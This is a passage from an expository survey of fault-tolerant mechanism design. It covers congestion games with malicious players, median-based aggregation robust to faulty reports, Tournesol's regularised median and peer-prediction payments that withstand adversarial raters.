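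The malicious traffic uses the first road, both middle roads and the last road. This slows the middle stage, so some ordinary drivers switch to the bypasses, which eases congestion on the first and last roads. If 9 per cent of the traffic is malicious, the trip takes 1.485 hours instead of 1.5, a saving of 1 per cent. The saving can be much larger when delay rises more steeply with traffic.

The windfall depends on the malicious player choosing the most harmful route given where the others are driving, without considering how they will react. A player who planned ahead could keep the trip in this network at 1.5 hours by driving like everyone else, so a windfall isn't reliable against such an attacker. Babaioff and colleagues leave open which networks have a windfall and which have a loss.

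A designer might try to get the same benefit without malicious agents by having a mediator recommend actions to the players. *Fear in Mediation* does this for a variant of the El Farol game, which has no windfall of malice. But it proves that no mediator can improve on the best Nash equilibrium in a large class of games, including the congestion games with a windfall.

### Welfare guarantees without an equilibrium

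All of these calculations assume that the selfish agents reach an equilibrium, which may be unrealistic if faulty agents keep changing what they do. Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, make a weaker assumption. They consider games that agents play repeatedly and define an agent's regret as

(average payoff from the best single action in hindsight) − (average payoff actually received).

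The only assumption is that the selfish agents' regret approaches zero over time, which simple learning methods can achieve whatever the other agents do. The faulty agents may do anything, unlike the malicious players in the traffic model, who pursue a known goal.

In one of their examples, k souvenir sellers choose where to stand each day, and n tourists buy from the first seller they meet. Any seller whose regret approaches zero eventually averages at least n/(2k − 2) sales a day, even if all the other sellers are faulty. With five sellers and 800 tourists, that is 100 sales a day, compared with an equal share of 160.

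If one of the five sellers stayed home, the other four would average 200 sales each. The fifth could stand next to one of them, chosen at random, and expect at least half that number. Blum and colleagues prove that even if the others move every day, the fifth would have averaged at least 100 sales over the whole period by staying at some fixed location. A seller with almost no regret must do nearly as well.

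A second result covers total welfare in valid games. Suppose internet providers choose which cities to serve, and welfare is the number of people with access. This game is valid because each additional provider adds less welfare when more are already active, receives at least as much as it adds, and never reduces the total. If k providers minimise regret and any number of faulty ones join them, average welfare is eventually at least half of what the k providers could have achieved alone with perfect coordination.

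This guarantee holds for any f, but faulty providers can do only limited harm in this game. They can crowd into the wrong cities and take customers from others, but they can't cut anyone off. Blum and colleagues note that in some other games, adding faulty players makes welfare arbitrarily bad, even if everyone else minimises regret.

### Why some large games tolerate faults by themselves

A faulty agent does less harm if each agent has little influence on the others. Gradwohl and Reingold (2014), in *Fault tolerance in large games*, use this to show that some games with many players tolerate faults even though nobody designed them to. They study two classes of games:

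- In a λ-continuous game, one agent's change of action changes any other agent's payoff by at most λ, which is a small number.
- In an anonymous game, an agent's payoff depends on its own action and on how many others choose each action, but not on who chooses it.

*Large Games* uses an approximate version of fault-tolerant equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating, whatever up to f other agents do. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021) summarise its results. Every Nash equilibrium tolerates a number of faults proportional to n if individual influence is low enough, and an anonymous game has at least one equilibrium that tolerates a number proportional to √n.

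In a continuous game, the payoff from any action changes by at most fλ if f agents become faulty. In the original equilibrium, no alternative was better than the suggested strategy. The suggested strategy may now be worth up to fλ less and an alternative up to fλ more, so an agent can gain at most 2fλ by switching. This gain is no more than ε as long as f ≤ ε/(2λ). If λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the number of faults the game can tolerate grows in proportion to n.

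Gradwohl and Kalai give the example of people deciding whether to go out during a pandemic. Suppose staying at home is worth 0.4, and going out is worth 1 − p, where p is the share of other people who go out. In one equilibrium, each person goes out with probability 0.6, so going out is also worth 0.4 on average.

With only two people, if one always stays at home by mistake, going out is worth 1 to the other. Following the equilibrium strategy gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76, so switching to always going out gains 0.24. With 1,001 people, of whom 50 always stay at home, p falls only to 0.57 for the rest. The equilibrium strategy then gives 0.418 and always going out gives 0.43, a gain of 0.012, which is probably too small for most people to change their plans.

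Anonymous games need a different argument, because one person's choice may greatly affect the others' payoffs. For example, going out might be safe until exactly half the others are out and dangerous after that. Such games can still tolerate some faults, roughly because the randomness in people's choices masks them. If 1,000 people each toss a coin to decide whether to go out, the number who do will typically differ from 500 by about 16, so two or three faulty people hardly change the chance that it passes the threshold.

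An exact equilibrium, in which agents gain nothing by deviating, is harder to achieve. Vasal and Berry (2020), in *Fault Tolerant Equilibria in Anonymous Games*, prove that one exists if the non-faulty agents have a best response that allows for the faults, whatever strategies they start from. They also show that many games fail this condition, although some still have an exact equilibrium.

A large number of players limits the harm only if each player's influence shrinks as the group grows. If the columns in the virus game become longer while L remains 10, one faulty computer can still join two columns and roughly double the expected loss of everyone in them. The second-price auction is just as vulnerable to one faulty bid however many bidders it has. Influence can shrink because of the nature of the game or because the designer chooses a rule that limits how much one report can change the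 result.

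## Which ways of combining reports withstand both manipulation and faults?

Averaging is the usual way to combine numerical reports, but it puts no limit on the influence of a single report. Suppose five people who live along a straight road are choosing where to put a bus stop. Their ideal places are at kilometres 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and the average is 5.2. The person who wants it at 9 can move it there by reporting 28, because the average of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 28 is 9. A typing error of the same size would move the bus stop just as far.

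Restricting reports to a scale from 0 to 10 limits how far any one report can move the average, but it doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. The person at 9 still gains by reporting 10, which moves the average to 5.4.

### The median on a line

The median is the middle report when the reports are sorted, which is 5 in this example. It works well when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has an ideal point (their peak) and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), Black showed in 1948 that choosing the median peak is then strategyproof. The median peak would also win a majority vote against any other point.

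Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy under the median rule. Suppose the number of reports is odd and the median is above your peak when you report truthfully. Changing your report to another point below the median doesn't change the median. Changing it to a point above the median either leaves the median where it is or moves it up, further from your peak. The same argument works in reverse if the median is below your peak, and if it is at your peak, you already have the outcome you want.

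This argument assumes nothing about the other reports, so the incentive guarantee holds even if all the other n − 1 agents are faulty.

When the number of reports is even, a rule that takes the point halfway between the two middle reports can be manipulated. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two voters, one of whom wants 0 while the other reports 1. The first voter can get 0 by reporting −1. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports avoids this.

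Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask each person only for their peak. According to Jia's (2026) summary of the result in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, the efficient strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike are generalised medians, which take the median of the real reports and some fixed "phantom" reports. With five real reports and four phantoms, the outcome is the fifth smallest of the nine. Two phantoms at each end of the road give the ordinary median. If all four are at the low end, the outcome is the smallest real report. Truthful reporting is still a dominant strategy, but one faulty report can now move the bus stop to the low end of the road.

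### How far can faulty reports move the median?

Suppose there are n = 2m + 1 reports, of which f are faulty, and f is at most m. The median is the (m + 1)th smallest report, so at least m + 1 reports are at or below it. At most f of these are faulty, which leaves at least m + 1 − f honest reports at or below the median. By the same reasoning, at least m + 1 − f honest reports are at or above it. If h₁ ≤ h₂ ≤ … are the 2m + 1 − f honest reports in order, it follows that

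h₍ₘ₊₁₋f₎ ≤ median ≤ h₍ₘ₊₁₎.

If two faulty reports are added to the five honest ones at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, then n = 7, m = 3 and f = 2, so the median lies between the second and fourth honest reports, which are 4 and 6. If both faulty agents report a million, or any other number above 6, the bus stop goes to 6. If they both report minus a million, or any other number below 4, it goes to 4.

*AutoPilot* (2026), a fault-tolerant system whose computers share performance measurements, relies on a weaker version of this result. With at least 2f + 1 reports, the median stays within the range of the honest reports, which is 2 to 9 in the example. When f = m, no stronger guarantee is possible, because the two limits are then the smallest and largest honest reports.

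The median therefore provides both guarantees. Rational agents report truthfully whatever the faulty agents do, so the bound applies to everyone's true peaks.

The median also offers some protection against collusion. It moves up only if somebody whose peak is at or below it reports a point above it, and that person ends up worse off. No coalition can therefore make all its members better off, although bribes may still work. In the group of five, the person at 9 could pay the person at 5 to report 9, which would move the bus stop to 6.

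### When honest people disagree

The bound is useful only if the honest reports near the middle are close together. Suppose nine people vote on a scale from −1 to 1. Four honest people report −1, while three honest people and two faulty ones report 1. The median of the honest reports is −1, but the median of all nine is 1, so the two faulty reports move the outcome across the whole scale.

A larger crowd doesn't solve this problem. If a tenth of a very large crowd is faulty, the median stays between roughly the 44th and 56th percentiles of the honest reports. The faulty tenth can shift the outcome by only about 0.14 standard deviations when honest opinions follow a bell curve, but if honest people form two distant camps of nearly equal size, these two percentiles may be at opposite ends of the scale.

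In the example, a designer may accept either end of the scale as the outcome, just as Lamport and colleagues accepted either decision when the generals were evenly divided. But for the four people at −1, the faulty agents have produced the worst possible result.

### Robust averages without an incentive guarantee

Designers of fault-tolerant machine learning often use other rules. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) describes two. The trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the largest and smallest reports, at least f at each end, and averages the rest. Krum scores each report by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the report with the lowest score. Under certain conditions, both have statistical guarantees when fewer than half the reports are faulty. Krum requires n to be at least 2f + 3.

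Neither rule makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy. Take the five people on the road, with f = 1. If everyone is honest, the trimmed mean discards 2 and 9 and averages 4, 5 and 6, so the bus stop goes to 5. If the person at 6 reports 9 instead, the rule discards 2 and one of the 9s and averages 4, 5 and 9, which moves the stop to 6, where that person wants it. Krum also selects 5 if everyone is honest. But if the person at 9 reports 6, two reports are at 6 and Krum selects 6, which is closer to 9.

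Both rules work as intended if the non-faulty participants are honest, for example when they are computers running the right program. If participants are strategic, the number of false reports may far exceed f.

### The median in several dimensions

For decisions with more than one dimension, the simplest extension of the median is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. Truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy for people who care about the straight-line distance to their ideal point, because a false report can't bring any coordinate of the outcome closer to that point. The bound on faulty reports also applies to each coordinate. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes strategyproof rules for the broader case where people may care more about some coordinates than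 others.

However, the coordinate-wise median does not keep the protection against collusion. Suppose three people want the points (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), so the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1). If the second and third people both report (1.5, 1.5), the outcome moves there, which is closer to the points those two want.

The outcome also depends on the choice of axes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that, for the same three points, rotating the axes by 45 degrees moves the outcome from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5) in the original coordinates, even though the reports stay the same.

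They give another example in which three people divide a budget between three projects. Each wants to spend everything on a different project, so the reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each project gets zero in two of the three reports, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0) and the group spends nothing.

A designer who wants a better rule has little choice, according to a recent result by Jia. He considers deterministic strategyproof rules in which one person can't move the outcome arbitrarily far while the other reports stay fixed. This is a weak outcome guarantee for f = 1. He also requires the rules to treat everyone alike, respect unanimous reports, and shift the outcome by the same amount as the reports when they all shift together. Every such rule uses a fixed set of perpendicular axes and, along each axis, selects the value at a fixed rank, such as the third smallest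 of nine. That rank can't be the smallest or the largest.

If a rule selects the kth smallest of n reports in each coordinate, the outcome stays within the range of the honest reports in that coordinate as long as the number of faulty reports, f, is at most k − 1 and at most n − k. The median rank therefore tolerates the most faults. Jia also proves that, for three or more people, the coordinate-wise median has the best worst-case total distance between the outcome and people's ideal points of any strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike. The median's total distance is never more than about 1.55 times the minimum.

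### The geometric median

The geometric median does not depend on the choice of axes. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, and on a line it is the ordinary median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare it to a tug-of-war in which each voter pulls the outcome towards their report with the same force, however far away the report is, and the outcome settles where the pulls cancel out. In the budget example, the geometric median gives each project a third of the money.

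Because a distant report pulls no harder than a near one, a minority can't move the outcome arbitrarily far. Suppose there are T honest and S faulty voters, with S < T, and that all the honest reports are within a distance Δ of their own geometric median. The outcome is then within

Δ / √(1 − (S/T)²)

of that point. With seven honest voters and two faulty ones, this is about 1.04Δ. With five and four, it is 1.67Δ. The bound depends on the most distant honest voter, so it is weak if even one honest person has an unusual opinion. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) notes that no algorithm can recover the honest voters' geometric median exactly when some participants are Byzantine.

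Truthful reporting isn't a dominant strategy, because a voter can change the direction of their pull by reporting a different point. In a numerical version of an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, one voter is at (0, 0) and another is so far east that they always pull due east. A third voter wants the point (0, 3.46). If they report it honestly, the outcome is about (1, 1.73), which is 2 away from their ideal. If they report (1.5, 2.6) instead, that point becomes the outcome, and it is only 1.73 away.

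El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure such gains with α-strategyproofness. A rule is α-strategyproof if the truthful outcome is never more than 1 + α times as far from a voter's ideal point as the best outcome that voter could get by lying. They prove that the geometric median is not α-strategyproof for any fixed α.

In their counterexample, equal numbers of voters report (X, 1), (X, −1), (−X, 1) and (−X, −1), where X is large. These voters disagree strongly about east and west but very little about north and south. When the outcome is near the centre, each voter pulls it almost directly east or west. Moving it slightly east barely changes the directions of these pulls, so the other voters resist little, but moving it the same distance north turns every pull slightly south, which makes their resistance X² times as strong.

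Another voter can exploit this difference by reporting a point closer to the east–west line. They give up a little of the north–south movement they want but gain much more east–west movement. For a suitable ideal point and enough other voters, lying reduces the distance between the result and that ideal point by a factor of more than (1 + X²)/(8X). This factor is about 12.5 when X = 100 and grows without limit as X increases.

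The gain is large only relative to the distance between the truthful outcome and the ideal point. In this example, that distance is V^(−3/2) with V other voters, or a millionth of a unit when V = 10,000. The gain also depends on the ideal point being in a very precise place. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice, but they also see a risk of escalation. If many voters shift their reports towards the most divisive dimension, the others have even more reason to do the same, and the vote may end up ignoring every other dimension.

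### When is the geometric median approximately strategyproof?

They recover an approximate guarantee by making assumptions about the other voters. The others' reports must come independently from the same smooth distribution, in at least five dimensions and with a finite average distance from the origin. If there are enough voters, the geometric median is then α-strategyproof with high probability, apart from an error that can be as small as the designer likes. The value of α is the maximum, over all directions u of length 1, of

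‖Hu‖ / (uᵀHu) − 1.

The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the average distance at the geometric median. It describes how strongly the crowd's reports resist a shift of the median in each direction. If the resistance is equal in all directions, α is 0. If the strongest resistance is four times the weakest, α is between 0.25 and 3. In a simulation with 500,000 reports and 5,000 strategic voters who all wanted the same outcome, the gain from lying increased as the distribution became more stretched.

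A designer could reduce α by rescaling the dimensions before computing the geometric median, so that voters pull less strongly in the most divisive dimensions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, with many voters, the right rescaling would remove the incentive to lie, but they leave open whether such a rescaling always exists and how to find it.

This incentive guarantee is harder to combine with faults than the one for the ordinary median. It holds for most reports drawn from a fixed distribution, but faulty agents may coordinate and choose the reports that distort the result most. The bound on the outcome still holds against such agents if the other voters are honest, but the theorem no longer shows that those voters have little to gain by lying.

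### Why there is no general solution

All these results assume that people's preferences are single-peaked. Suppose three people decide how a chatbot should answer a medical question, and the options in order are a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer. One person votes for a refusal and another for a partial answer. The third most wants a full answer but thinks a partial answer is worse than a refusal. If she votes honestly, the median is the partial answer, her last choice. If she votes for a refusal, she gets her second choice. Her preferences are not single-peaked, so the proof that honesty is best doesn't apply to her.

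By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three outcomes can win and preferences are unrestricted, every deterministic strategyproof rule is a dictatorship. The dictator may be the faulty agent, so no such rule can protect the outcome against even a single fault.

Drawing one ballot at random is strategyproof, since a voter's ballot matters only if it is drawn. But the two faulty voters in the group of nine would decide the outcome with probability 2/9. Otherwise, the designer has to assume restricted preferences, as Moulin did, or settle for a weaker equilibrium, as Eliaz did.

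### Limiting each voter's influence on Tournesol

Tournesol is a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which ones they would recommend more widely. Its developers have tried to deal with both strategic and malicious users. An early description, *Tournesol* (2021), stresses the importance of strategyproof learning. The platform then used a framework called Licchavi. *Strategyproof Learning* (2021) shows that Licchavi, like the geometric median, is approximately strategyproof when there are many voters, but not in general.

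Another problem for a platform of this kind is that most videos get few ratings. If the only person who has rated a video is malicious, the median is whatever that person reports, even if most of the platform's users are honest. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the usual outcome guarantee with Lipschitz resilience, which requires that removing any one voter change each score by at most L. F malicious voters can then change a score by at most F × L. Neither the average nor the median meets this requirement.

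Their alternative, the quadratically regularised median, is the score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θᵢ|,

where the θᵢ are the voters' reports. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the score towards 0, while each voter pulls with a force of 1. With L = 0.1, a single malicious voter can move an unrated video to 0.1 at most, even by reporting a million.

In the earlier example with four honest people at −1 and three at 1, the score is −0.1. Adding the two faulty reports at 1 moves it to 0.1, while the ordinary median jumps from −1 to 1. But the rule can also understate a view that everyone shares. If nine people all report 1, the score is only 0.9, and it takes ten people to reach 1.

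For a single score, this rule is also strategyproof. With nine reports and L = 0.1, it gives the same result as taking the median of those reports and ten phantom reports at −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9. Someone who submits one number and has single-peaked preferences about the result therefore has no reason to lie.

*Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes the more complex system that Tournesol has used since September 2023. The system converts each user's comparisons into personal scores, puts these on a common scale and combines them. To prevent people from gaining influence through fake accounts, it gives initial trust only to users with email addresses from certain domains, such as the World Health Organization's. Users can vouch for one another, but a user's vouches create at most four times the trust that the user has received. Less trusted users get some extra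 voting rights, totaling at most 2 plus a tenth of the trusted votes per video.

The final step uses a variant of the regularised median with L = 0.1. Adding one full vote at this step can change a video's displayed score by up to 10 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Tournesol aims for a point about a fifth of the way up the ranked personal scores, rather than the middle, so that a video does well only if most users like it. This makes it easier for a hostile group to lower a score. Without the regularisation, a group with slightly more than a fifth of the votes could push a video below all its honest scores, while with the median it would need about half.

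Hoang and colleagues tested the system on simulated users, some of whom scored videos in the opposite way to everyone else. A smaller L protected better against these users, but a larger L was more accurate when most users were trustworthy. The test favoured the system by assuming that everyone with initial trust was trustworthy. On the real platform, over 10,000 active users had made more than 190,000 comparisons of some 35,000 videos. Each video appeared in only about 11 comparisons on average, so the limits on individual influence matter a good deal.

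The theorems for the full system bound how much users can change the result, but they do not show that it is in users' interest to compare honestly. Users submit comparisons, which affect several personal scores at once, so the argument for a single number doesn't apply. A later section covers a rule that uses the median to train reward models and does address incentives.

### Checking reports against other evidence

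A designer can also look for faulty reports directly. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) proposes strategyproof mechanisms for a planner who polls a sample of people in a network about their preferences. Because these mechanisms may not be robust to Byzantine agents, the paper adds an audit committee of other people in the network.

The auditors learn how much effort each person makes at an initial price and use this to estimate that person's preferences. They compare the estimate with what the person reported, and the planner rejects the report if many auditors find a large mismatch. This works only if people's behaviour reveals enough about their preferences and enough of the auditors are honest. Byzantine agents still cause some error unless the sample is large.

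## Can payments draw honest reports when some raters are adversarial?

The median gives people a reason to report truthfully if they care where the bus stop goes. Someone who labels pictures for a flat fee may not care about the result, and earns as much for random answers as for careful ones. A company could pay only for correct answers, but it often cannot tell which are correct. Peer prediction instead pays raters according to how their reports relate statistically to other raters' reports.

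### Why paying for agreement is not enough

The simplest scheme pays two raters when their answers match. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces it to a 2004 computer game in which two players saw the same picture and earned a reward if they described it the same way. But players do best by guessing what others will say. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

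Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a better scheme, peer prediction, in 2005. It uses the fact that a rater's own opinion is evidence about other people's. If you liked a restaurant, you should think the next customer is more likely to like it too. With suitable payments, honest reporting is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium among agents who have private information and maximise their expected payoff.

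However, honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. Another is for all raters to give the same answer without looking. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) notes that honesty is typically not the equilibrium that pays best, and shows how to modify the scheme so that it is for questions with two possible answers.

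Faulty raters add false reports to the data, and they can also change which report pays best for everyone else. Suppose raters earn a dollar for matching a randomly chosen peer. Rosa thinks a blurry picture shows a bus, and she expects 60 per cent of the other non-faulty raters to think so too. If nobody is faulty, she should answer "bus". But if 20 per cent of raters are faulty and always answer "no bus", her chance of a match is 48 per cent with "bus" and 52 per cent with "no bus". She can then expect to earn more by lying, as can everyone who sees the picture as she does.

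### A crowd of rational and faulty raters

In *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021) designed payments for such a crowd, to their knowledge for the first time. In their model, n raters all answer the same m questions, such as whether there is a bus in each of m pictures. The raters' opinions on each question come from the same probability distribution, independently of the other questions, and the company doesn't know this distribution.

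Up to f of the raters are faulty. They can pool their opinions and report whatever they like. The others are rational and care only about their expected payment, so the model does not rely on honest raters. A rational rater chooses one way of turning opinions into reports and applies it to every question. She might report truthfully, always say "yes", or change one answer in five at random.

Schoenebeck and colleagues want the mechanism to be ε-informed-truthful, where ε is a small amount of money. It has to meet three conditions whatever the faulty raters do:

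- If the other rational raters are truthful, no rational rater gains more than ε by doing something else.
- Nothing else that the rational raters could do together would pay any of them more than ε above what truthfulness pays, even if the faulty raters changed their behaviour to help.
- Truthfulness pays strictly more than answering without regard to one's opinions.

The first condition is an approximate version of Eliaz's fault-tolerant equilibrium, except that it concerns expected payments. The second discourages raters from coordinating on a different equilibrium. The third matters because forming an opinion takes effort. A company can scale up all payments by the same factor until the difference in pay is worth the effort. The standard goes back to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), which did not cover faulty raters.

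### Paying for information instead of agreement

The payment measures how much one rater's reports reveal about another's. Let P(x, y) be the share of questions on which Rosa reports x and another rater, Sam, reports y. Let P(x) and P(y) be the shares on which each of them gives that answer. The measure, a form of mutual information, is

I = ½ Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|,

where the sum covers all pairs of answers. If Rosa's and Sam's reports are unrelated, P(x, y) equals P(x)P(y) and I is zero.

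Suppose Rosa and Sam each think half the pictures show a bus, and they agree on 80 per cent of all the pictures. Sam reports truthfully. The table shows what Rosa can expect over a very large number of pictures.

| What Rosa does | Both say yes | Only Rosa says yes | Only Sam says yes | Both say no | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports truthfully | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Changes one answer in five at random | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
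| Tosses a coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always says yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every answer | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

If Rosa is truthful, P(x)P(y) is 0.25 for each pair of answers, and each actual share differs from this by 0.15. Half the sum of the four differences is 0.30. If she always says yes and Sam says yes on half the pictures, the shares in the table are exactly what unrelated reports would give, so she earns nothing. She would still earn nothing if Sam also always said yes, even though they would then agree on every picture.

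With a limited number of pictures, the coin-tosser earns a little by luck. The measure averages about 0.04 for coin-tossing on 100 pictures. If judging all the pictures takes effort that Rosa values at $3, the company could pay her $20 times the measure. She would then earn $6 for truthful work and about 80 cents for tossing a coin.

The data-processing inequality implies that Rosa cannot raise her expected payment by misreporting. If her reports depend only on her opinions and chance, they can't contain more information about Sam's reports than her opinions do. In this example, changing a share q of her answers at random multiplies the payment by |1 − 2q|, which is never more than 1.

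But there is a problem in the last row of the table, where reversing every answer pays exactly as much as telling the truth because it preserves all the information. The definition of informed truthfulness allows this, since it requires truthfulness to pay strictly more only when compared with uninformative answers. Rosa therefore has no financial reason either to reverse her answers or to avoid doing so.

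### From payments to robust statistics

The example has so far assumed that Rosa's peer, Sam, is truthful, but a peer may be faulty. The simplest response is to choose the peer at random. Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that this mechanism is ε-informed-truthful with ε equal to 4f/(n − 1), plus an error that disappears as the number of questions grows. With 101 raters, of whom five are faulty, ε is at least 0.2. Truthfulness earns only 0.3 in the example, so limiting the gain from lying to about 0.2 is a weak guarantee. With eight faulty raters, ε is at least 0.32, and the theorem guarantees nothing, however many questions there are.

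A better mechanism has to estimate the payment from everyone's reports in a way that the faulty raters can hardly influence. Let I now be the average mutual information between Rosa's true opinions and those of the other rational raters. Suppose the company has a payment rule with two properties, whatever the faulty raters do:

- If all the rational raters are truthful, Rosa earns at least I − ε₁.
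- Whatever the rational raters do, she earns at most I + ε₂.

The mechanism is then (ε₁ + ε₂)-informed-truthful if I is greater than ε₁ + ε₂. For example, if I is 0.3 and both errors are 0.01, truthful reporting earns at least 0.29 and no other strategy earns more than 0.31, so nobody can gain more than 0.02 by lying. If the raters ignore their opinions, their reports contain no information about one another, and none of them can earn more than 0.01.

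The data-processing inequality solves the incentive problem, but the company still has to estimate a relationship from data, a small part of which may be false. Statisticians call this robust learning, and Schoenebeck and colleagues use an algorithm by Qiao and Valiant to do it.

### How many faulty raters can the mechanisms tolerate?

The first application assumes that every pair of raters is related in the same way, so that Rosa's opinions match Sam's as often as they match anyone else's. The questions don't need to have correct answers. To calculate Rosa's payment, the company assigns each question to one of her n − 1 peers and compares her answer with that peer's. This gives a batch of K comparisons for each peer, where K is m/(n − 1), rounded down.

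A faulty rater can falsify their whole batch but not anyone else's, which makes the false data easier to detect. With 100 comparisons per batch, most truthful peers will agree with Rosa on between 72 and 88 of them. A faulty peer who agrees with her on only 20 is easy to detect, and one who stays within the normal range does little damage. The error of Qiao and Valiant's algorithm is proportional to (f/n)/√K, so it shrinks as each rater answers more questions.

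Their theorem requires that at most one batch in 900 is false. The same limit applies to the payment mechanism, so it tolerates faulty raters only if they make up less than 1/900 of the crowd, or about 0.11 per cent. A crowd of 10,000 could include 11 faulty raters, but a crowd of 500 could not include any.

The theorem also covers only cases in which all the rational raters use the same strategy. Schoenebeck and colleagues can't rule out an equilibrium in which these raters use different strategies and some earn more than they would by being truthful. It is also unclear how many raters are needed in practice. Their formula for a sufficient number contains the term 1/(1/900 − f/n)², which is at least 810,000, multiplied by an unspecified constant. Fewer raters may be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

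The second application assumes that each question has a correct answer. Raters make mistakes independently of one another, and all have the same error rates. This is a version of the Dawid–Skene model, which statisticians have used since 1979. The company divides the raters at random into three groups and the questions into two halves. To pay someone in the third group, it proceeds as follows:

1. It uses the first group's answers to the first half of the questions to estimate how often raters make each kind of mistake.
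2. With these error rates, it infers the correct answers to the second half of the questions from the second group's reports.
3. It pays the rater in the third group according to the mutual information between their reports and the inferred answers.

The groups then switch roles so that everyone gets paid. The mechanism guarantees outcomes as well as incentives. If the crowd is large enough and the rational raters are truthful, the company recovers the correct answers with high probability, apart from possibly mixing up the labels.

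It tolerates even fewer faulty raters, however. Estimating the error rates involves comparing three raters' answers at a time, and one faulty rater is enough to spoil a group. The share of spoiled groups can therefore be three times the share of faulty raters, which lowers the limit to 1/2,700, or about 0.04 per cent. That allows at most three faulty raters in a crowd of 10,000. Inferring the correct answers imposes a separate limit, which is much less strict unless the raters are barely better than chance. With two possible answers and raters who are right 80 per cent of the time, this second limit is about 13 per cent.

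These low limits come from the learning algorithm, not from paying for mutual information. Schoenebeck and colleagues show that a company can replace it with any better algorithm of the same type. The first mechanism would then tolerate the same share of faulty raters as the new algorithm, and the second up to a third of that share.

### A scheme that tolerates up to one half

*Incentives for Federated Learning* (Liu and Wei, 2020) reaches a far higher limit in a related setting. In federated learning, users train models on their own data and send the company only the models. Liu and Wei want to pay users for submitting their best classifier, such as a program that decides whether a picture shows a bus.

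The company runs two users' classifiers on the same unlabelled pictures. In the two-answer version, a user earns 1 if both classifiers give the same answer for a picture, and loses 1 if their classifier's answer for a second picture matches the other classifier's answer for a third. The subtraction removes the reward for agreement unrelated to the pictures. With the numbers from Rosa's example, a truthful user earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 per picture, and one whose classifier always answers yes earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Someone who reverses every answer loses 0.3, whereas they would receive the full reward under the mutual-information payment. The scheme can punish reversal because it is built on the assumption that truthful classifiers are better than chance, which makes agreement a good sign.

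To find out how many faulty users the scheme tolerates, add a classifier's error rate on pictures with a bus to its error rate on pictures without one, and subtract the sum from 1. Call the result d for a typical truthful classifier and d* for the best possible one. If truthful classifiers are wrong on 20 per cent of each kind of picture, d is 0.6. The most harmful thing a faulty user can submit is the best possible classifier with all its answers reversed. Truthfulness therefore remains the best response as long as

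f/n < d/(d + d*).

If truthful classifiers are as good as any classifier could be, d equals d* and the limit is one half. If d is 0.6 but a perfect classifier is possible, the limit falls to 37.5 per cent.

So the figure of one half depends on ordinary users already having the best possible classifier. The formula also requires that there be only two labels and that different users' errors be independent once the true label is known. This last assumption limits the damage a faulty user can do, because they can exploit only their knowledge of the true label.

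The guarantee is also weaker than the one in the Rowdy Crowds paper, which requires that faulty raters have almost no effect on what truthful ones earn. This one ensures that truthfulness remains the best response, but not that it still pays well. Suppose that half the pictures show a bus, truthful classifiers are right 80 per cent of the time, and no better classifier is possible. A truthful user earns an average of 0.18 per picture if nobody is faulty, but only 0.036 if 40 per cent of users submit reversed classifiers. Telling the truth still pays more than lying, but perhaps not enough to make it worth training a good classifier.

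Liu and Wei tested their scheme on image classifiers, in one case with simulated attacks that made up 30 per cent of the reference answers. On pictures of handwritten digits, payments fell as a user misreported more labels, as they should. On a harder set of pictures, they fell less steadily. The tests had no human participants, so they provide little evidence about whether people would respond to the incentives.

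### Replacing incentives with a few trusted checks

A company that judges some of the material itself can tolerate many more faulty raters. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers a manager who wants to select the best items from a large collection, such as the best tenth of 10,000 short texts. There are as many raters as items, and each rates a small random selection. Some raters are reliable. The others, who may be the majority, may do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave.

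Let r be the share of reliable raters, β the share of items the manager wants to keep, and ε the acceptable loss in average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is enough for each rater to judge 1/(βr³ε⁴) items and the manager 1/(βε²). Neither number grows with the size of the collection. If the share of reliable raters falls by half, each rater may have to judge eight times as many items, but the manager's work hardly changes.

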